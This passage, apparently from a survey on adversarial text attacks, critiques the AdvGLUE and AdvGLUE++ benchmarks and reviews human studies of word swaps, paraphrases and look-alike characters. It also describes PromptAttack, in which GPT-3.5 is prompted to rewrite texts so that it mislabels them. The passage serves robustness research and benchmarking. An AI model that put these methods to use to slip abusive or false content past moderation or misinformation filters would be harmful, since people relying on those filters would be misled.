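| Word | TextFooler | Swaps words for near neighbours | 431 | Yes |
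| Word | TextBugger | Misspells important words | 933 | Yes |
| Word | BERT-ATTACK | Swaps in words that BERT suggests | 324 | Yes |
| Word | SememePSO | Swaps words that share basic units of meaning | 496 | Yes |
| Word | CompAttack | Combines the other four kinds of change | 362 | Yes |
| Sentence | SCPN, T3 and AdvFever | Reword the sentence | 672 | Yes |
| Sentence | StressTest and CheckList | Add irrelevant text | 1,013 | No |
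| Human-written | CheckList | Tests negation and the order of events | 303 | No |
| Human-written | StressTest | Tests reasoning about numbers | 194 | No |
| Human-written | ANLI | Uses sentences that people wrote to fool a model | 193 | No |
| Human-written | AdvSQuAD | Reuses the distracting sentences of AddSent and AddOneSent | 57 | No |

Annotators therefore checked only eight of the fourteen attacks, leaving about 35% of the 4,978 test items unchecked. Wang and colleagues consider those items valid by definition or because crowdworkers had already approved them. That seems reasonable for StressTest's distractions, which add phrases such as "and true is true" to the end of a sentence.

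Some of AdvGLUE's attack labels are debatable. It counts typos as word-level because TextBugger picks out important words and misspells them one by one, but the survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes AdvGLUE's attacks as character-based, word-based and syntax-based. More than a third of AdvGLUE's word-level items are TextBugger's typos, so a model that handles misspellings well will look robust to word-level attacks in general.

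T3 counts as sentence-level because Wang and colleagues used T3(Sent), the version that changes only the root vector. They also seem to have used it to edit the original text, whereas the T3 paper used it to add a new sentence. In their example, T3 changes "has" to "had" in "Jobs has never really let this idea go", which a reader would take for a word-level attack.

### From a raw attack to a benchmark item

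The eight attacks went through four steps:

1. Each attack altered GLUE texts to fool one of three surrogate models: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models.
2. A transfer filter kept only the texts that also fooled the other two surrogates.
3. A second automatic filter looked for texts that had stayed close to the original. It dropped word-level texts with more than 15% of their words changed. For sentence-level texts, it ranked each attack's output by BERTScore and kept the most similar.
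4. Five annotators labelled each remaining text.

The 15% rule is strict for short texts and lenient for long ones. An attack can't change any word in a six-word sentence, since one word is 17% of it, but it can change six words in a 40-word sentence. The rule also applies regardless of which words change, so replacing "hardly" with "just" in a long review would pass.

BERTScore measures how similar two texts are by comparing the vectors that BERT gives their words in context. For each word of the new text, it finds the most similar word in the original by cosine similarity. The average of these best matches is the precision. Doing the same from the original to the new text gives the recall, and the usual score combines the two:

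BERTScore = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a paraphrase shortens "The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us" to "The soup was cold". Every word of the short version has a close match in the long one, so precision might be 0.95. But "waiter" and "ignored" have no good match in the short version, so recall might be only 0.75. Together these give a score of 0.84. BERTScore therefore penalises omissions that a one-way entailment check would miss. It is less likely to penalise a reversal of meaning, because opposites such as "hot" and "cold" tend to have similar vectors.

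Another drawback of ranking is that when most of an attack's paraphrases are poor, the top-ranked ones can be poor too. AdvFever, for example, applies 23 templates meant to preserve meaning, but it turned a remark that a video game is probably more fun than the film into a sentence beginning "There exists a lot more fun than the film".

### The annotators and their agreement

The annotators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each task, 100 people first labelled 20 ordinary GLUE examples and saw the correct answer after each one. Only those who got at least 85% right could continue, which left 70 people for film reviews and 33 for MNLI. The instructions followed an earlier study of human performance on GLUE, *Human vs. Muppet* (2019), but that study had set its pass mark at 65%.

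An attacked text stayed in the benchmark if at least four of its five annotators chose its original label. This filter tests validity but not meaning preservation or naturalness, and some of the texts it kept would fail on both. For example, SememePSO changed "influenced" to "infected" in a question about which strangers had most influenced your life. People could still tell that it was meant to ask the same thing as the question it was paired with.

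The agreement rule also rejects some good texts. Wang and colleagues tested the qualified workers on 100 unaltered examples per task, and the majority label was wrong for 5% of the film reviews and 15% of the MNLI pairs. At least that share of ordinary texts would therefore fail the rule, as would any that only three of the five workers labeled correctly.

### What survived, attack by attack

The table gives simple averages over the five tasks. "Usable" is the share of attempted attacks that fooled the surrogate and passed every filter. The filter rate is the share of successful attacks that a filter removed. Agreement is Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

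| Attack | Success before filtering | Usable | Filter rate | Agreement before | Agreement after | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 70% | 4.7% | 94% | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 56% | 3.1% | 94% | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| SememePSO | 72% | 4.7% | 94% | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| CompAttack | 58% | 4.2% | 92% | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| TextBugger | 77% | 7.9% | 90% | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
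| T3 | 85% | 6.0% | 93% | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| SCPN | 71% | 5.5% | 93% | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| AdvFever | 2% | 0.6% | 82% | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.73 |

AdvFever fooled the models so rarely that its last four figures rest on very few texts, and on two tasks none of them survived.

Neither level clearly yields more usable texts. Word-level attacks average 4.9% and sentence-level attacks 4.0%, but leaving out AdvFever raises the sentence-level figure to 5.7%, and leaving out TextBugger's typos lowers the word-level figure to 4.2%. The two levels also faced different similarity filters, and a stricter BERTScore cut-off would have made T3 and SCPN look worse even with the same attacks.

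The human accuracy column is a poor measure of how well people read these texts. Wang and colleagues calculated it by picking one annotator at random for each surviving text and checking that person's label against the majority's. But the filter had kept only texts on which at least four of the five annotators agreed, so a randomly chosen annotator should match the majority at least 80% of the time. Lower figures, such as T3's 0.78 on film reviews, must be due to which annotators happened to be picked. A better measure would need new annotators who had no part in choosing the texts.

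The same selection raises the agreement scores. T3's average kappa of 0.41 after filtering includes a kappa of only 0.10 on Quora questions, even though at least four of five people agreed on every text. Kappa can be that low when nearly all the texts have the same label, because people would then often agree by chance.

### Where the 90% went

Wang and colleagues conclude that around 90% of the generated texts either change the original meaning or mislead annotators, but AdvGLUE's own breakdown doesn't support that claim. Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024) repeat the figure in *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* and report reaching the same conclusion when they attacked Tibetan models.

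The breakdown covers only the word-level attacks. Averaged over the five attacks and five tasks, this is what happened to every 100 successful ones:

| What happened | Number of texts |
|---|---|
| Failed to fool the other surrogates | 54.6 |
| Had too many changed words | 25.9 |
| Left the annotators too divided | 7.7 |
| Led the annotators to agree on a different label | 4.6 |
| Entered the benchmark | 7.2 |

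Software removed about 80 of every 100 texts before anyone read them, and people rejected about 12 more. The software may have removed some texts that kept their meaning. A text that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may still be an accurate paraphrase, and a complaint may still be clearly a complaint after 20% of its words are changed.

People still rejected 63% of the texts they saw, and the rate varied greatly with the kind of change. They kept 63% of TextBugger's typos but only 30 to 34% of the texts from each of the four other word-level attacks. This fits the HotFlip study, where misspellings hardly affected readers. There is no such breakdown for T3, SCPN or AdvFever, so their filter rates don't show how many of their texts people rejected.

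The 63% can't represent all word-level attacks either, because the transfer filter probably left the annotators with a higher share of texts whose correct label had changed. If a swap really turns a negative review into a positive one, every competent model should change its answer, and the text will pass the filter easily. An attack that exploits a quirk of one model and leaves the meaning alone is more likely to fail.

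This may help explain why results for TextFooler differ so much. Jin and colleagues' two judges gave the original and attacked versions of film reviews the same label 92% of the time. In AdvGLUE, only 37% of the TextFooler film-review texts shown to annotators passed. The transfer filter is unlikely to be the only cause, because AdvGLUE also had a much stricter four-out-of-five rule, different judges and different attacked models.

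### How models did on the survivors

ELECTRA had the highest average on ordinary GLUE, 93.16, but scored 41.69 on AdvGLUE. BERT fell from 85.76 to 33.68. DeBERTa scored highest of the six standard models on AdvGLUE, but still fell from 92.67 to 60.86. Training designed to make models robust helped little. One method, SMART, raised RoBERTa's score by 3.5 points but lowered BERT's by 3.4.

The six models averaged 56% accuracy on word-level items, 52% on reworded sentences, 40% on sentences with irrelevant additions and 34% on human-written items. Rewording was therefore only slightly harder for the models than word changes. Irrelevant additions were much harder than rewording, though AdvGLUE classes both as "sentence-level". The items with irrelevant additions also covered one task fewer than the reworded ones, and annotators did not check them.

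ELECTRA's score of 41.69 doesn't mean that attacks on it succeed 58% of the time, because the test contains only the few adversarial texts that passed AdvGLUE's filters. An attacker who applied TextFooler to 100 ordinary texts would get about five that met AdvGLUE's standard. But that standard is stricter than many attackers need. Someone attacking one known spam filter doesn't care whether the message would also fool two others.

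The selection also explains how a model can score below chance. ELECTRA got only 23% on RTE, where guessing would give 50%. All three surrogates got every filtered text wrong, so another model that has learned similar shortcuts will get most of them wrong too. But some of the effect is specific to one trained copy of a model. When Wang and colleagues retrained BERT from a different random starting point, the new copy got 42% of the TextFooler items right, although the surrogate BERT had failed on all of them.

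Cao and colleagues object that AdvGLUE stays the same while models change, so later models may be immune to some of its texts. They propose repeating the attacks and the human filtering whenever a new model, dataset or attack appears. That would keep the benchmark difficult, but scores from different years would no longer be comparable.

### GPT-4 and AdvGLUE++

*DecodingTrust* (2023) tested two OpenAI models on AdvGLUE. GPT-4 scored 78.4% with its best prompt and GPT-3.5 scored 67.4%, compared with 65.8% for the best model on AdvGLUE's public leaderboard. GPT-4 scored 88.3% on the unaltered versions of the same texts, so the attacks lowered its score by about ten points, compared with 27 for the leaderboard model. Warning GPT-4 in the prompt that someone might have tampered with the text made almost no difference.

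GPT-4 got 32% of sentence-level items wrong on average, compared with 20% of word-level items. But not every sentence-level attack was harder than every word-level one. GPT-4 got 37.5% of SCPN's items wrong but only 23% of T3's, slightly fewer than the 25% it missed for TextFooler, a word-level attack. These rates include mistakes that GPT-4 would have made on the original texts. On the items with Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, GPT-4 got all 57 right and GPT-3.5 got 51, whereas BERT had got only six. However, AdvGLUE pairs the question with the distracting sentence alone, which is easier than finding the right answer in a passage that contains both the answer and the distracting sentence.

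GPT-3.5 sometimes replied that a sentence was jumbled or made no sense. The scoring counts these replies as failures because the prompt allowed only the task's labels, but a person might well say the same about some of these texts.

*DecodingTrust* also introduced AdvGLUE++, a set of about 42,000 texts built with the five word-level attacks against three open chat models, Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. These models have no separate classification layer, so the attacks lowered the probability that the model would write the correct label. GPT-4's accuracy was 56% on the texts built against Alpaca, 59% on those built against Vicuna and 63% on those built against StableVicuna.

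*DecodingTrust* presents AdvGLUE++ as a stronger attack, but it describes no human filtering of the texts. In AdvGLUE, people had rejected 63% of the word-level texts they saw, so many AdvGLUE++ texts probably have the wrong label. The results on Quora questions also suggest this. GPT-4 got 92% of AdvGLUE's question pairs right but only 23% of the AdvGLUE++ pairs built against Alpaca, far below the 50% it would get by guessing. Changing one word in one of two equivalent questions can easily give them different meanings, and a model that then labels them as different is marked wrong. The low score could also be due to weaknesses that GPT-4 shares with Alpaca, which was trained on the outputs of a closely related model, GPT-3.5.

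### Scores from 2025

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) ran both benchmarks on models current in April 2025. The five-task averages below are calculated from their results.

| Model | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE on MNLI only | AdvGLUE++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 76.8% | 74.4% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.6% | 77.7% | 55.8% |
| Grok 3 | 74.8% | 53.7% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 50.4% | 54.1% |

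None of the four beat GPT-4's 78.4% from 2023, but that doesn't show that newer models are less robust. Deniz and colleagues used 576 texts, apparently from AdvGLUE's small public set, while *DecodingTrust* used the larger test set. With only 121 MNLI pairs, a score can easily be off by eight or nine points. Deniz and colleagues also give no scores on the unaltered texts, so GPT-4o's 50% on MNLI could be due as much to how it uses the answer "maybe" as to the attacks.

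In their tests, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, trained on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, scored exactly 0% on both film reviews and RTE. The format of its answers is almost certainly the reason, because each task has only two labels and random guesses would be right about half the time. The model probably wrote replies from which the software couldn't extract a label, though Deniz and colleagues treat the low scores as evidence that this kind of training makes models fragile.

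All four models in the table scored 72 to 76% on AdvGLUE's filtered Quora question pairs but only 45 to 50% on the Quora pairs in AdvGLUE++, about what random guessing would give. Researchers still treat such gaps as a lack of robustness. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed language models, measures robustness as the fall in accuracy from GLUE to AdvGLUE++. Under that measure, a model loses points whenever an attack changes the correct answer and the model gives the new one.

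## People as judges and as authors of word-level attacks

The annotators of Adversarial GLUE saw only texts that had already fooled three models, and they only chose a label. Dyrmishi and colleagues showed people the unfiltered output of nine word-level attacks and asked about the label, the meaning and any signs of tampering. They had 378 participants, while none of the papers that introduced the attacks had used more than six judges.

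### A questionnaire in three parts

The survey used nine attacks from the TextAttack library with their default settings: TextFooler, PWWS, BAE, BERT-ATTACK, SememePSO, CLARE, Kuleshov (named after its first author), and FGA and IGA, which both use genetic algorithms. The attacks targeted copies of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to label film or Yelp reviews as positive or negative.

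The attacks produced 25,283 texts that fooled the models. Dyrmishi and colleagues selected 3,168 of them for the survey, each at most 50 words long and with up to 40% of its words changed. In the questionnaire, they first explained that a program had altered some of the texts by replacing words, without indicating that the replacements were meant to be synonyms.

1. **Single texts.** Each participant read five attacked reviews and five unrelated originals, shuffled and one at a time. They chose a sentiment, said whether the text respected the rules of grammar, rated how clear its meaning was, and decided whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Anyone who suspected a computer then marked the suspicious words.
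2. **A known number of changes.** Participants saw four more attacked reviews, learned how many words the attack had changed in each, and marked that many.
3. **Comparison with the original.** The same four reviews appeared beside their originals. Participants said whether the changes had added grammatical errors and whether the meaning had survived.

Each person saw nine attacked texts, one from each attack. Of the participants, 178 answered advertisements on LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels. The other 200 came from Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants. They received £3 and had to pass two attention checks. Among all participants, 136 were native or bilingual English speakers, 183 had professional proficiency and 59 had limited proficiency. All three groups labelled the attacked texts about equally well.

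### Labels, meaning and suspicion

People correctly labeled 71.86% of attacked texts and 88.78% of originals. They suspected that 60.33% of attacked texts and 21.43% of originals had been altered. Results varied widely between attacks.

| Attack | Right label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning kept, from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| SememePSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
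| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| All attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28% of attacked texts in a different class from the original. That overstates the damage, since people also mislabelled 11% of the reviews nobody had touched. Suppose readers make that same 11% of errors whatever sentiment a text now has. Then the share of reviews whose sentiment an attack really reversed is

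(88.8% − accuracy on attacked texts) / (88.8% − 11.2%)

This gives about 22% for the nine attacks together, 43% for BAE and 4% for TextFooler. The TextFooler figure is uncertain because it rests on only 192 judgements. For four attacks (FGA, TextFooler, Kuleshov and IGA), accuracy didn't differ significantly from accuracy on the originals, but with samples this small, the tests could have missed a real loss of several points.

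The attacks preserved the label much better than the meaning. The options in the third part were "no", "somehow", "almost" and "yes", so the average of 2.11 is barely above "somehow", and no attack reached "almost". People gave TextFooler's texts the right label nearly as often as the originals, but rated their meaning only halfway between "somehow" and "almost". The earlier dispute over TextFooler had compared different judges looking at different texts. Here one pool of people answered both questions, and the gap between label and meaning remained.

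BAE's results were nearly the opposite of TextFooler's. People found its texts less suspicious than most, but labelled them only slightly more accurately than chance. The words BERT suggests fit the sentence but may reverse its meaning. An attacker who needs a text to look ordinary would therefore choose a different attack from one who needs it to keep its message. Dyrmishi and colleagues don't report how many texts passed both tests. If the two were independent, people would label about 29% of attacked texts correctly and not find them suspicious, compared with 70% of originals.

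At these suspicion rates, people would correctly sort about 69% of an even mix of real and attacked texts, almost exactly the result that Morris and colleagues got from a much smaller group. Both figures are probably higher than they would be in ordinary reading, where readers haven't just been told that some of the texts are altered. People suspected attacked texts only 25.5% of the time when they rated the meaning "very clear", little more often than they suspected originals, but 86.8% of the time when they rated it "not clear".

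People found it harder to identify the exact words that had been changed. In texts they already suspected, they marked 45% of the changed words, and when they knew how many to look for, they found 52%. The paper gives no baseline for the 52%, but about a quarter of the words in that part's texts had been changed, so marking words at random would have found about a quarter of the changes, roughly half as many as people found.

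An error in the analysis may explain the odd results on grammar. According to the paper, people were more suspicious of texts in which they saw no grammatical errors (73.0%) than of texts in which they saw some (44.6%), and they reported fewer errors when more words had changed. BERT-ATTACK reportedly had the fewest errors when people read its texts alone and the most when they read them beside the originals, while the reverse was reported for CLARE. But participants were asked whether the text *respects* grammar rules, so "yes" meant that the grammar was correct. If the analysis counted "yes" as a report of errors, correcting the mistake would reverse all of these results, and they would make sense. The paper's conclusion that grammar has no bearing on suspicion is therefore doubtful.

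### Why more changes raised suspicion but not mislabelling

People found texts with a larger share of changed words more suspicious, less clear, and less faithful to the original. However, the size of the change had no measurable effect on whether they chose the right label.

For sentiment, it matters more which word changes than how many do. Turn "The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us" into "The soup was cold and the waiter adored us", and one swap has removed half the complaint. "The broth was chilly and the server disregarded us" has four swaps and is still a complaint, but each replacement gives the reader another chance to notice something odd. (Both examples are invented.)

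The finding could hide a real effect of further swaps within a given review. An attack normally stops once the model changes its answer, so the heavily altered texts are the ones whose classification was hardest to change. Many of these were probably strongly worded reviews, whose sentiment people could also recognise after several swaps. A review that flipped after one swap may have depended on that word, for people as well as for the model. This selection also suggests that a cap on changed words, such as the 15% limit in Adversarial GLUE, does more to keep a text looking natural than to protect its label.

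In about 78% of the survey's judgements on single attacked texts, more than 15% of the words had changed, so Adversarial GLUE's filter would have rejected those texts. Suspicion rises with the share of changed words, so the 60% figure is probably too high for attacks on longer texts, where a few swaps change only a small share of the words.

### People in the attacker's place

If algorithms choose poor replacements, people might choose better ones. To find out, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, recruited 43 crowdworkers to fool a RoBERTa model that labelled 93.8% of film reviews correctly. The workers did four tasks, with four reviews in each:

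| Task | Success |
|---|---|
| Write a review with a given sentiment that the model labels correctly | 90% |
| Write a review that the model gets wrong | 80% |
| Change words in an existing review, with no limits | 86% |
| Change words while keeping the meaning and grammar | 49% |

The first three tasks were practice. In the last two, workers could replace words but not add or delete any. After every round of changes, the page showed the model's new prediction and its confidence, and coloured each word by how much it affected the prediction. Workers had to submit at least 15 rounds per review.

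The drop from 86% to 49% shows how much the attackers had relied on being free to change what the review said. Inexperience doesn't seem to be the main reason for the lower figure, since academic researchers in language processing did even worse on the last task.

Mozes and colleagues then ran four algorithms on the same 170 reviews from the last task. A separate group of 240 people rated the results on a scale from 1 to 5, half of them for sentiment and half for naturalness. A text counted as keeping its sentiment if its average sentiment rating fell on the side of 3 that matched the original sentiment.

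| Attacker | Fooled the model | Kept the sentiment, of those | Both | Loss of naturalness | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 0.50 | 10.9 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 0.67 | 515 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 0.17 | 140,956 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 0.20 | 293 |
| Genetic algorithm | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | −0.16 | 3,558 |

The "both" column is the product of the two columns before it, so it is approximate. The last two columns cover only attacks that fooled the model and kept the sentiment.

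People were worse than every algorithm at preserving the sentiment, even though they were instructed to preserve it. Their failed attacks, which left the model's prediction unchanged, preserved it 90% of the time, so many of their successful attacks must have worked by changing what the review said. In those cases, the model was right to change its prediction. The page may have encouraged this, because after every round it showed workers how much they had changed the model's output but not the review's meaning.

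*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, a 2026 paper that shares an author with this study, describes the result the other way round, with human attacks remaining valid more often than automated ones. The sentiment ratings don't support that.

The human attacks that fooled the model didn't differ significantly in naturalness from those of any algorithm. But the comparison included only the human attacks that also kept the sentiment, about 48, which is too few to show that human and algorithmic attacks are equally natural. The genetic algorithm's texts may well have been more natural than people's.

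#### How efficient people really were

People had a clear advantage in the number of queries, averaging 10.9 for a successful attack that kept the sentiment, while the algorithms needed hundreds or thousands. That average leaves out the queries used to colour the words by importance. Measuring importance takes one query per word, so colouring a 200-word review would take about 200 queries, close to BAE's total for a whole attack. TextFooler's total of 515 queries includes its own measurement of word importance.

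People were also slow. They took an average of 111 minutes to complete the last task, or nearly half an hour per review. An attacker has to limit queries when a website blocks anyone who submits too many posts, and has to work quickly to attack thousands of texts.

Mozes and colleagues suggested limiting the algorithms to the same number of tries as people. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, later set a limit of 50 queries, estimating that social media sites allow 10 to 100 posts a day. With this limit, BERT-ATTACK still fooled a BERT model on 35% of single sentences from a propaganda test. It failed on all of the news articles, which averaged 709 words, because it used all 50 queries working out which words mattered.

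#### Which words people chose

A follow-up by Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, examined individual word swaps in attacks that had preserved the text's sentiment. People chose more familiar words than TextFooler did. Their replacements were typically about half as common as the originals in the model's training texts, compared with about a twelfth as common for TextFooler. Algorithms often replace a word like "annoying" with one like "galling", which keeps the meaning but stands out.

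People's replacements were also closer in meaning to the originals than those of TextFooler, BAE and SememePSO, as measured by the distance between counter-fitted word vectors. The genetic algorithm did slightly better than people on this measure, perhaps because it uses the same vectors to find synonyms. Even people had to give up some of the meaning to fool the model. The replacements in their successful attacks were further from the original words than those in their failed attacks (an average distance of 0.52 against 0.44).

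### Whether valid word-level attacks exist

In the human study, crowdworkers found word-level attacks that preserved the label for about 28% of the long film reviews, and TextFooler found them for about 92%. So for these reviews, attacks that are valid in this sense are not as rare as the findings of Morris and Hauser had suggested they might be.

In one of the reviews, the writer recommends a film to anyone who has trouble sleeping and wonders how big stars could appear in "one of the dullest movies" the writer has seen. TextFooler changed only one word, replacing "dullest" with "neatest". RoBERTa's prediction switched to "positive", but readers gave the altered review the lowest possible sentiment rating, 1.0, and found it nearly as natural as the original (4.0 against 4.5). The crowdworker's version, which called the film one of the "simplest" and changed several other words, also fooled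 the model and received a sentiment rating of 1.4.

Both are real errors by the model, but neither is evidence against Morris or Hauser. "Neatest" doesn't mean "dullest", so the swap would fail a test of meaning preservation, and readers kept the label only because the rest of the review is about falling asleep. Mozes and colleagues asked their raters about sentiment and naturalness, but not whether the two versions meant the same thing. People told to write attacks that preserve the meaning failed on about half the reviews, and often changed the sentiment when they succeeded. This suggests that such attacks are rare, though the question is still open. Mozes and colleagues wonder whether allowing only single-word swaps is too restrictive for people and programs alike, and propose changing whole phrases instead.

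### TCAB: more texts and lower scores

*TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest of the three human tests by number of texts. The collection contains 1.5 million successful attacks on BERT, RoBERTa and the similarly designed XLNet, and was built to train programs to recognise which attack altered a text. Five crowdworkers rated each of 5,581 attacked texts from 1 to 5 for sentiment or for abusiveness. A positive or abusive text kept its label if the median rating was above 3, and a negative one if it was below 3.

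By this rule, 67.6% of the texts kept their label. The rate ranged from 61.1% to 73.9% across the twelve attacks, but it varied more by task. Between 48 and 52% of texts kept their label on the three sentiment datasets, compared with about 81% on the three abuse datasets. Some of the attacks change characters instead of whole words, so the range across attacks doesn't describe word-level attacks alone.

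The sentiment figures are much lower than those of the other two studies, even for the same attacks:

| Attack | Dyrmishi, short reviews | Mozes, long film reviews | TCAB, short film texts | TCAB, long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 86% | 93% | 43% | 41% |
| Genetic algorithm (FGA) | 84% | 86% | 48% | 57% |
| SememePSO | 64% | 82% | 52% | 49% |
| BAE | 55% | 82% | 31% | 45% |
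| Unaltered texts | 89% | Not reported | Not tested | Not tested |

The results in the first two columns are compatible because long reviews contain more clues to the writer's opinion, and the attacks changed only about 4 to 8% of their words.

The rating procedure probably had a large effect on TCAB's figures. Its raters saw no unaltered texts, so nobody knows how many of those would have kept their label. Any positive or negative text with a median rating of exactly 3 counted as having lost its label, while Mozes and colleagues left out texts with an average of exactly 3. The VIPER attack replaces letters with similar-looking ones, which should give readers little trouble, yet only 35% of its long film reviews kept their label, a smaller share than for TextFooler. This suggests that the raters or the scoring rule, and not the attacks, caused many of the losses.

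The 81% for abuse may be too high. Asthana and colleagues attacked only abusive texts, since few people would want a filter to catch a harmless one, so a rater who called everything abusive would have agreed with every original label. But a high rate is plausible, because abusive comments often contain several insults, and swapping one leaves the others. In one comment, TextFooler replaced the opening insult, "moron", with "cretin". XLNet then classified the comment as harmless, although the rest of it calls its readers fools with small brains or none.

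Software may detect attacked texts that readers miss. Asthana and colleagues trained programs to distinguish attacked texts from ordinary ones, and the programs were right 91.7% of the time on average, far more often than the people in the Dyrmishi survey. However, the programs had the advantage of access to what happened inside the attacked model.

### Fact-checking, where every word counts

All three studies used English texts and covered only sentiment or abuse, where a text can lose much of its detail and keep its label. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest in which six teams attacked models that detect misinformation. The human test used attacks on the task of checking claims against Wikipedia. Twelve people, half of them contestants and half organisers, judged 100 successful attacks from each team beside the originals,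 with the differences highlighted.

The human judges decided that the three teams that replaced words had preserved the meaning in only 7%, 11% and 14% of cases. A team that used look-alike characters, such as the digit 1 for the letter l, scored 99%, and a team that combined such characters with some word replacement scored 96%. The contest's automatic ranking had put these last two teams at the bottom and the team with 11% first.

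The judgments were strict partly because the instructions counted any altered name, place or year as a change of meaning. This is reasonable in fact-checking, because moving an event from 1990 to 1991 can make a true claim false. But the judges didn't decide whether each claim was still true or false, so the figures measure only whether the meaning was preserved, and more of the attacks may have been valid.

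### The missing survey of sentence-level attacks

Dyrmishi and colleagues had hundreds of readers judge texts altered by many word-level attacks, with unaltered texts for comparison. Nobody appears to have done a comparable study of sentence-level attacks, though three studies from 2024 to 2026 fill small parts of the gap.

Two linguists compared 350 pairs of successful attacks for a study by Przybyła, McGill and Saggion. One text in each pair came from a word-replacement attack, usually a form of BERT-ATTACK. The other came from an attack that inserted pieces of a language model's rephrasings, and these pieces were often several words long. When the linguists had a preference, they chose the rephrased text as closer in meaning to the original in 64 to 75% of cases, depending on the task, and as more natural in 40% (fact-checking) to 59% (news articles). They agreed on 75% of their clear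 choices about meaning and 63% of those about naturalness, where chance would give 50%.

*A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers (2024)* includes a small human test of whole-sentence paraphrases of financial news. People judged that paraphrases from a program trained to fool a classifier kept the correct label in 59% of cases, against 50% for a rival attack. Before that training, the program's paraphrases always kept the label but fooled the classifier only about an eighth as often, so the label changes evidently came from the training.

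The 2026 experiment on deception is the closest counterpart to the study of human attackers. Participants rewrote whole personal stories to mislead a model that classifies stories as true or invented, with up to ten tries and feedback after each. They got the model to classify 53% of invented stories as true and 52% of true stories as invented. Their success rate was about the same as that of the crowdworkers who could only swap words.

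A second group of 349 people rated how realistically each version followed from a three-sentence summary of the original story. The 293 human rewrites scored lower than the originals, so the researchers dropped the 70 lowest-rated before calculating those success rates. They didn't have to drop any rewrites by a language model. This check is looser than a comparison with the full original, because a rewrite can omit or change every detail the summary leaves out and still follow from it.

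## Language models as authors of attacks and judges of meaning

In the deception experiment in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, three language models paraphrased each statement up to ten times and received the classifier's confidence scores along the way. A simple prompt told them to keep the meaning and add at most 20 words. Researchers now also use language models to judge whether the meaning has survived, a task they used to give to paid readers.

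### PromptAttack: asking a model to fool itself

*An LLM Can Fool Itself* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2023) introduced PromptAttack, in which the attacked model writes the attack. The prompt contains a text with its correct label, a request for a new version that keeps the meaning but should get a different label, and one of nine editing instructions. A second form of the prompt adds five examples of the edit. The attack is black-box and untargeted.

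A filter then checks the new text. For the character- and word-level instructions, it allows at most 15% of the words to change, the same limit as in Adversarial GLUE. For all nine instructions, it requires a BERTScore at least as high as the average for that benchmark's texts, about 0.93. If a text fails, PromptAttack submits the original instead, and the attempt normally counts as a failure.

The table shows how often each instruction worked on GPT-3.5, averaged over the GLUE tasks.

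| Level | Instruction | Success without examples | Success with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Put typos in up to two words | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Character | Change up to two letters | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| Character | Add up to two characters at the end | 8.9% | 10.4% |
| Word | Replace up to two words with synonyms | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Word | Delete up to two unimportant words | 5.3% | 8.4% |
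| Word | Add up to two neutral words | 9.7% | 13.4% |
| Sentence | Add a meaningless handle, such as @fasuv3 | 13.7% | 15.2% |
| Sentence | Paraphrase the sentence | 9.6% | 15.0% |
| Sentence | Change the sentence structure | 11.8% | 17.0% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that sentence-level edits are the strongest. With examples, these had an average success rate of 15.7%, compared with 12.3% for character edits and 9.5% for word edits. But the lead comes entirely from film reviews, where paraphrasing succeeded 39% of the time and restructuring 49%. On the other tasks, sentence edits averaged 11.3% and character edits 13.0%. The comparison is also uneven because the 15% limit doesn't apply to sentence-level edits.

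Film reviews may be special because the prompt asks for a different label but the same meaning, and the easiest way to change a review's label is to change its sentiment. One critic called a film with almost nothing of interest in it "a triple-espresso endurance challenge", and GPT-3.5's restructured version called the challenge "exhilarating". GPT-3.5 then labelled the review positive, and some readers might agree. Adding ":)" to the end of a sarcastic negative review was a cleaner attack, since it also changed the label to positive but left the review's words unchanged.

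PromptAttack can also try all nine instructions and count a success if any works. This raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 to 42.5% without examples and 48.3% with them. If the nine had worked independently, at least one would have succeeded about 60% of the time without examples, so they tend to succeed on the same texts. Some of these successes may be luck, because GPT-3.5 ran at its default settings, which let its answers vary. A fair baseline would be how often GPT-3.5 mislabels the unaltered text at least once in nine tries.

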